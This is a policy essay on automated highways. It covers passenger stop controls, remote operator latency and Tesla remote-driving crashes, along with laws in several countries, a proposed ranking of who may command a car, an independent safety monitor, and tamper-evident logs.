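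Passengers should have a few seconds to cancel an accidental stop. When more than one person is on board, as in a shared taxi, an attacker could cancel a victim's request, so the car should stop anyway unless everyone agrees to cancel or a member of staff has checked the cancellation. Someone might press the button repeatedly for fun. The operator can deal with that through its terms of service, as railways do with fines, and should not make the button harder for everyone else to use.

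Passengers need to know at once that the button has worked. Sidley quotes a clause in the draft global regulation that requires immediate feedback when a user tries to activate an ADS feature, and passengers who ask to stop should get at least as much. A light and a voice could confirm the request, and the voice could then say where and when the car will stop, such as "stopping on the right in 20 seconds". If the car has to keep driving because it is in a tunnel, the voice should say so. A passenger who hears nothing may assume the button is broken and try to open a door or grab the wheel.

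The doors need a mechanical release, because electric handles may not work after a crash or a power failure. China requires one on new models from January 2027. On a highway, though, getting out can be more dangerous than staying in, and one passenger in Wuhan judged that it was. The car should keep the doors shut while it is moving and unlock them once it has stopped. It should warn passengers which side the traffic is on, but never trap them inside, since it may not detect smoke or a violent passenger.

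Manufacturers should test all this with ordinary people. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in April 2026, as guidance for the new UN rules, that test users should resemble the people expected to use the ADS and not just be engineers. For an automated highway, test users should include children, older people, wheelchair users and people who cannot see a screen. The United States is further behind. NHTSA is still taking comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that might include chapters on accessible design and on how people interact with the ADS.

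Approval tests can check that an override works on a new model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires such tests for automated parking, with one person intervening from inside a moving car and another from outside. But an override button can later fail unnoticed because people rarely use it. Suppose its circuit fails once every 10 years on average. If a mechanic tests it every two years, a passenger who presses it at a random moment has about a 10 percent chance of finding it broken. If the car tests the circuit daily, the chance falls to about one in 7,000.

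A daily electrical test can miss faults such as a stop button jammed under a child's seat, so a person should also press the button at each inspection and check that the car stops. The highway entrance could check the date of the last successful test along with the software version, and turn away any car whose stop control has failed.

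## What should remote operators be able to do, and whose command wins?

A passenger's stop button gets a car out of danger, but the stopped car may then need help from a control room. An operator there can advise the car (remote assistance) or steer, brake and accelerate it (remote driving). The difference matters more in faster traffic because both the operator's view and the operator's commands are delayed.

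### Nine metres late

In 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, puts their average one-way delays between car and operator at 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo (2026) gives medians of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. The table shows how far a car travels during such delays.

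| One-way delay | At 2 mph | At 10 mph | At 30 m/s (67 mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 0.13 m | 0.7 m | 4.5 m |
| 250 ms | 0.22 m | 1.1 m | 7.5 m |
| 300 ms | 0.27 m | 1.3 m | 9 m |
| 500 ms | 0.45 m | 2.2 m | 15 m |

With 0.3 seconds of delay at 30 m/s, a stopped truck that looks 40 metres away on the operator's screen is really 31 metres away.

A remote driver has to wait for the picture to arrive and then for the command to travel back. Motional, a robotaxi developer, reported delays of 300 milliseconds in one direction and 80 in the other, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 11 metres. If the operator takes one second to react, the total delay is 1.38 seconds and the car covers about 41 metres before it begins to brake. With an ADS that reacts in 0.1 seconds, it would cover 3 metres. The delay also affects steering, because a car pointing two degrees off course drifts 1.4 metres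 sideways in 1.38 seconds, enough to cross a lane line.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The danger depends heavily on speed and surroundings. The German company Vay has delivered rental cars to customers in Las Vegas by remote driving since 2024, so the method can work on city streets.

The senator's staff also worry about millisecond delays in remote assistance, but this concern is less convincing. A car that needs a human answer within a fraction of a second isn't really driving itself. If an agent takes 30 seconds to answer, a car at 30 m/s travels 900 metres first, so the network delay hardly matters. Assistance is therefore useful on a highway only if the car asks early, for example about a closed exit 2 km ahead, or has already left the traffic.

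### Who makes the final check?

In remote assistance, the vehicle is supposed to make the final safety check. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that staff at Aurora, a maker of driverless trucks, can only give information or advice, which a truck acts on only when it can do so safely. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. According to May Mobility's letter, which the senator's office published with Interiano's, the company's agents approve or suggest driving choices, and the onboard system can reject, adjust or delay them.

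All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Markey's office suggests that a slow connection or an agent unfamiliar with American rules may have been to blame, but has no evidence for either.

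It also supports an objection from self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman. Waymo had told the Senate that its car "is always in charge of the dynamic driving task". In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman replies that the car can be in charge while a human does part of the task. If the car requests a person's help identifying what its sensors detect and drives accordingly, that person's mistake can cause a crash even though they never touch a steering wheel.

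### Tesla's remote-driving crashes

Tesla told Senator Markey that its staff can drive its robotaxis remotely at up to 10 mph. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from an independent analyst's newsletter, counts five crashes that happened while staff were driving remotely, based on Tesla's reports to NHTSA by late November 2026. In at least four, the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over.

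*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces 17 crash descriptions that Tesla had blacked out until May 2026, including two of crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, an operator took over a stopped car in Austin, turned left across the street, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator drove a car into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor on board.

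The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, after a car stopped on a dead-end road. According to the filing quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the car went onto a grassy slope and "made contact with a hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. This was the first report in which Tesla listed the driver type as remote.

Delay alone probably does not explain these crashes. At 8 mph, a car travels about a metre in 0.3 seconds, and fences and barricades do not move. A poor view or a misjudgement of the car's position seems more likely, though the filings do not give a cause. They also do not explain why the car's own collision avoidance failed to stop it from hitting a fixed object.

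Companies file crash reports only when something goes wrong, so every remote intervention in Tesla's reports was bound to end in a collision, as Electrek notes they all did. Judging the risk also requires the total number of remote drives, since three crashes in 100 would be terrible but three in 30,000 might be acceptable. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its staff intervene. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, but Waymo says it does not use remote driving, so its reports cannot show whether Tesla's operators are less skilful.

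Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo has an emergency tool that lets some American staff prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane. The steering angle is fixed, and Waymo says it has used the tool only in training.

The need for such tools will grow as cars lose their manual controls. Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so a firefighter cannot simply get in and drive it away.

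On an automated highway, remote driving makes sense for moving a stopped car at walking pace with its collision avoidance on. It is a poor fallback at 30 m/s because the operator's commands would arrive too late to deal with the traffic.

### How the law limits the role

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who oversees the vehicle without having to watch it constantly. If a broken-down van blocks the lane and the car could pass it only by crossing a solid line, the car must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre, and can also deactivate the vehicle, which makes it stop in the safest place it can reach. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must refuse it.

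This divides the work well, because the human decides whether an exception to a traffic rule is reasonable and the car checks whether the path is clear. The law also requires the car to enter a minimal risk condition if its radio link breaks. On an automated highway, one failed phone mast could then stop many cars at once, unless "the safest place" to stop usually meant the next exit. A separate German ordinance for remote driving trials, in force since December 2025, gives the person driving remotely a driver's duties.

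Chinese cities have focused on staffing. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, but with approval one officer may cover up to three. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes a further rule that the company must dispatch staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes, though they may arrive later. Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong, requires at least one officer per three vehicles. Chongqing's law expressly provides for remote takeover, which Germany keeps separate from the technical supervisor's job.

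Ratios like these suit a trial but would be very expensive on a busy highway. At one officer per three cars, the 5,800 cars on 100 km of three-lane road would need more than 1,900 officers. Waymo has 70 agents for about 3,000 cars, or one per 43, and that approach produced San Francisco's backlog when Waymo's fleet was smaller. A better rule would set a maximum waiting time for help and require the company to meet it during a simulated blackout. Fifteen minutes is also too long if a car is blocking a lane, since the queue in the earlier highway example would reach 4.2 km by then.

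TechNode reports that the final text of China's national standard GB 44721-2026 also covers remote assistance. According to 凤凰网, the draft submitted for approval in June required the ADS to handle a failed connection or failed remote assistance using its onboard systems rather than remote staff. If the final text keeps this requirement, the standard addresses the most likely cause of the Wuhan stoppage.

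The United States has no federal standard for remote operators. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set rules on their location, delay, qualifications and reporting.

Liability is harder to settle, because a remote operator may do only part of the driving. Germany requires the vehicle's keeper to have insurance that also covers the technical supervisor. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised that the company, not the remote driver, should be liable for problems beyond the driver's control, such as a failed connection. This is fair because the driver doesn't choose the network or the car.

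China's draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while the automated function is active. A company that claims the function had nothing to do with the violation would have to prove it. Tesla's filings show why "active" needs a definition. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, although a person was driving remotely.

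### An order of precedence

None of these laws ranks everyone who might send a command to a car on an automated highway. The following order is a proposal based on the failures and rules described so far, and no authority has adopted it.

| Rank | Source of the command | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Onboard collision avoidance | Brake, swerve or refuse a movement to prevent a crash | Choose the destination |
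| 2 | Occupant | Require the car to stop or leave the highway | Choose a dangerous place to stop, or keep the car going against an order to stop |
| 3 | Road authority | Close lanes, lower speeds and clear an area | Cancel an occupant's request to stop |
| 4 | Police | Make one identified car leave traffic and stop | Cut its power at speed or send it into a closed lane |
| 5 | Remote operator | Answer the car's questions and help it out of a blocked position | Switch off collision avoidance or drive at highway speed |
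| 6 | Manufacturer | Impose temporary restrictions and install software in a parked car | Install software in a moving car or remotely change this order |

Each source of commands may choose only among the options that higher-ranked sources leave open. If the road authority closes a lane, for example, a remote operator can suggest any path that avoids it. This resolves many apparent conflicts, because usually one person cares whether the car stops and another cares where it stops.

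The occupant's high rank covers only a request to stop or leave, so a suspect cannot use it to keep driving when the police have ordered a stop. An occupant being abducted by means of a forged police order can still stop the car and get out. A real suspect could also stop the car before it reaches the officers waiting at an exit, but that seems acceptable because the police would still know where the car was.

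The road authority ranks above the police because its closures protect everyone on the road. An officer directing traffic by hand at a crash would have the same rank as the road authority, since the officer is doing the same job.

The manufacturer ranks last because its commands can reach the most cars and are rarely needed within seconds. But its software carries out all the other commands, so the ranking is useless if an ordinary update can rewrite it. The car has to store the ranking in a separate part that can be changed only in a workshop.

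### Three conflicts

Suppose a passenger presses the stop button in a car travelling at 30 m/s while an ambulance is 1 km behind, travelling at 40 m/s. At those speeds, the ambulance would catch up in 100 seconds. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes only 10 seconds, so the car can normally pull onto the shoulder and stop long before the ambulance arrives, leaving the lane clear.

If the road authority has reserved the shoulder for the ambulance, the car should go on to the next exit or emergency bay and tell the passenger how long this will take. The authority could delay the stop for up to, say, three minutes. If there is smoke in the car, the passenger cannot wait, so the car should stop as far to the side as it can. The authority then has to clear another lane for the ambulance, which it can do because it still directs the other cars.

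In the second conflict, a remote operator tells a stopped car to go forward and the car judges this unsafe. Suppose operators send a fleet 10,000 suggestions a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. If the cars catch nine out of ten of the dangerous ones, one gets through each day instead of ten. But if the cars also wrongly refuse 1 percent of the safe suggestions, about 100 cars a day will stay stuck.

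The car's command should win, but the operator needs to know what object the car won't approach. If it is a plastic bag, the operator can correct the label and the car can creep forward at 2 mph, with its sensors still able to stop it for a person or a solid object. If the car still won't move, someone has to go to it. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that San Francisco again needed tow trucks for stuck robotaxis during gridlock on 4 July 2026.

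The car's check and the operator's judgement can also fail together, because both may depend on the same camera. After the school-bus case, a sensible extra rule would require a second agent to look at a new picture before a remote answer can override a stop sign or red light that the car has detected.

The third conflict arises when the manufacturer orders an update while the car is moving. The car can download the file but should install it only after parking. Otherwise it could get stuck in traffic, as a NIO did in Beijing.

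If the old software is too dangerous to use until the end of the trip, the manufacturer can send a temporary restriction instead, such as a lower speed or an order to leave at the next exit. The car should apply it gradually and reject it if it would make the lane unstable. If the road authority has closed that exit, the car takes the following one.

### A small computer that can refuse

Something in the car has to enforce the order of precedence. A small, independent safety monitor is a safer choice than the main driving computer, which an attacker or a faulty update may already control. The monitor is a separate computer between the driving computer and the brakes and steering. It only blocks commands that break a few simple rules, and does not plan routes or interpret traffic signs.

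The computer scientist Lui Sha described the general approach in 2001. A complex program does the normal work, and a simple one that engineers can check thoroughly takes over when the complex one approaches a limit. Carnegie Mellon's 1997 safety board and openpilot's steering limits are more basic versions of this approach.

One useful rule compares the actual gap with the smallest safe one:

gap ≥ v·t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2a)

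Here v is the car's speed, t its reaction time and b how hard it can brake. The car ahead travels at speed u and can brake at a rate of a. The first two terms give the distance the car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the car ahead covers while stopping. Engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, published a fuller version of this rule in 2017.

The rule requires at least 22 metres between the two cars in the earlier stop-button example, which were 10 metres apart. The monitor would have rejected an order to close the gap to 10 metres, whoever sent it. An agreement to brake gently and equally makes the shorter gap possible, but it covers only deliberate braking, and a car that hits something can stop much faster.

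The monitor needs its own way to measure the gap, such as a separate radar, or it will repeat the main computer's measurement errors. Even with separate sensors, it will sometimes brake without cause. The 5,800 cars on the 100 km stretch travel a total of about 626,000 km every hour, so if each monitor braked without cause once per 100,000 km, there would be about six false alarms an hour. Requiring a second sensor to confirm the obstacle would reduce false alarms but also delay some necessary braking.

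### Commands that expire

A genuine, correctly signed command can still be out of date. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.8 metres in two seconds, most of the width of a lane, so a path that was clear when the operator looked may not be clear when the car receives the command. Each command should therefore state which car it is for, where it applies, when the operator sent it and when it expires. The monitor needs an accurate clock to check the times. May Mobility told Markey that its system already blocks expired commands.

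How long a command should remain valid depends on the command. Permission to pull out might last two seconds. In remote driving, each steering command might last half a second, after which the car begins to stop unless it has received another. At 10 mph, the car would travel 2.2 metres in that half second.

Restrictions should last longer than permissions. If a car loses its connection just after the road authority closes a lane, it should not treat the lane as open two seconds later. A closure could last 30 minutes unless the authority renews or cancels it, so a forgotten closure would not block the road all night.

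### Two people for a fleet-wide order

One employee should be able to help one car without anyone else's approval. An order that stops or redirects more than about 20 moving cars should need approval from two people, each signing it on a separate device, and the cars would check both signatures. The server must also count orders across the fleet, or a dishonest employee could avoid the two-person rule by sending the same command to 1,000 cars individually.

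The second approval adds little time compared with carrying out the order. If all 5,800 cars had to leave the highway and there were an exit every 5 km, about 290 cars would use each exit. A ramp that carries 1,500 cars an hour would need about 12 minutes to clear them. An extra minute for approval is reasonable to prevent a false alarm from emptying the road.

Some fleet-wide orders are safe enough for one person to give. Any shift manager should be able to stop new trips immediately, to avoid a delay like Waymo's in San Francisco. This order reduces the number of cars that need help and lets cars already on the road finish their trips.

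### Logs that investigators can trust

After a crash, investigators need to know who was driving. Motorhead found that two of Tesla's five remote-driving reports mentioned a remote person only in the written description, not in the field for the driver or operator. Tesla had blacked out its early descriptions, so outsiders could not have known that someone was driving remotely.

The car should record every command, the person who sent it, the picture that person saw and the result of the monitor's check. It should also record when control passes between the ADS and a human. According to Interiano, Aurora's system starts recording when a staff member opens the assistance tool, and it links the session to that person's user identity. A matching record in the car would let investigators compare the two.

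The car can make later changes to the log detectable by chaining the entries together with hashes, as a chip does with programs in remote attestation. Changing one entry then changes every hash after it. If the car sends the final hash of each trip to an independent body, the company cannot rewrite the log without creating a mismatch. Each hash is 32 bytes, so a million trips need only 32 MB, and the independent body learns nothing about where anyone went.

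The chain cannot detect an entry that was false when the car wrote it. The monitor should therefore write its own log, using its own sensors, so that the record of what the car did does not depend entirely on a driving computer that may be faulty or hacked.
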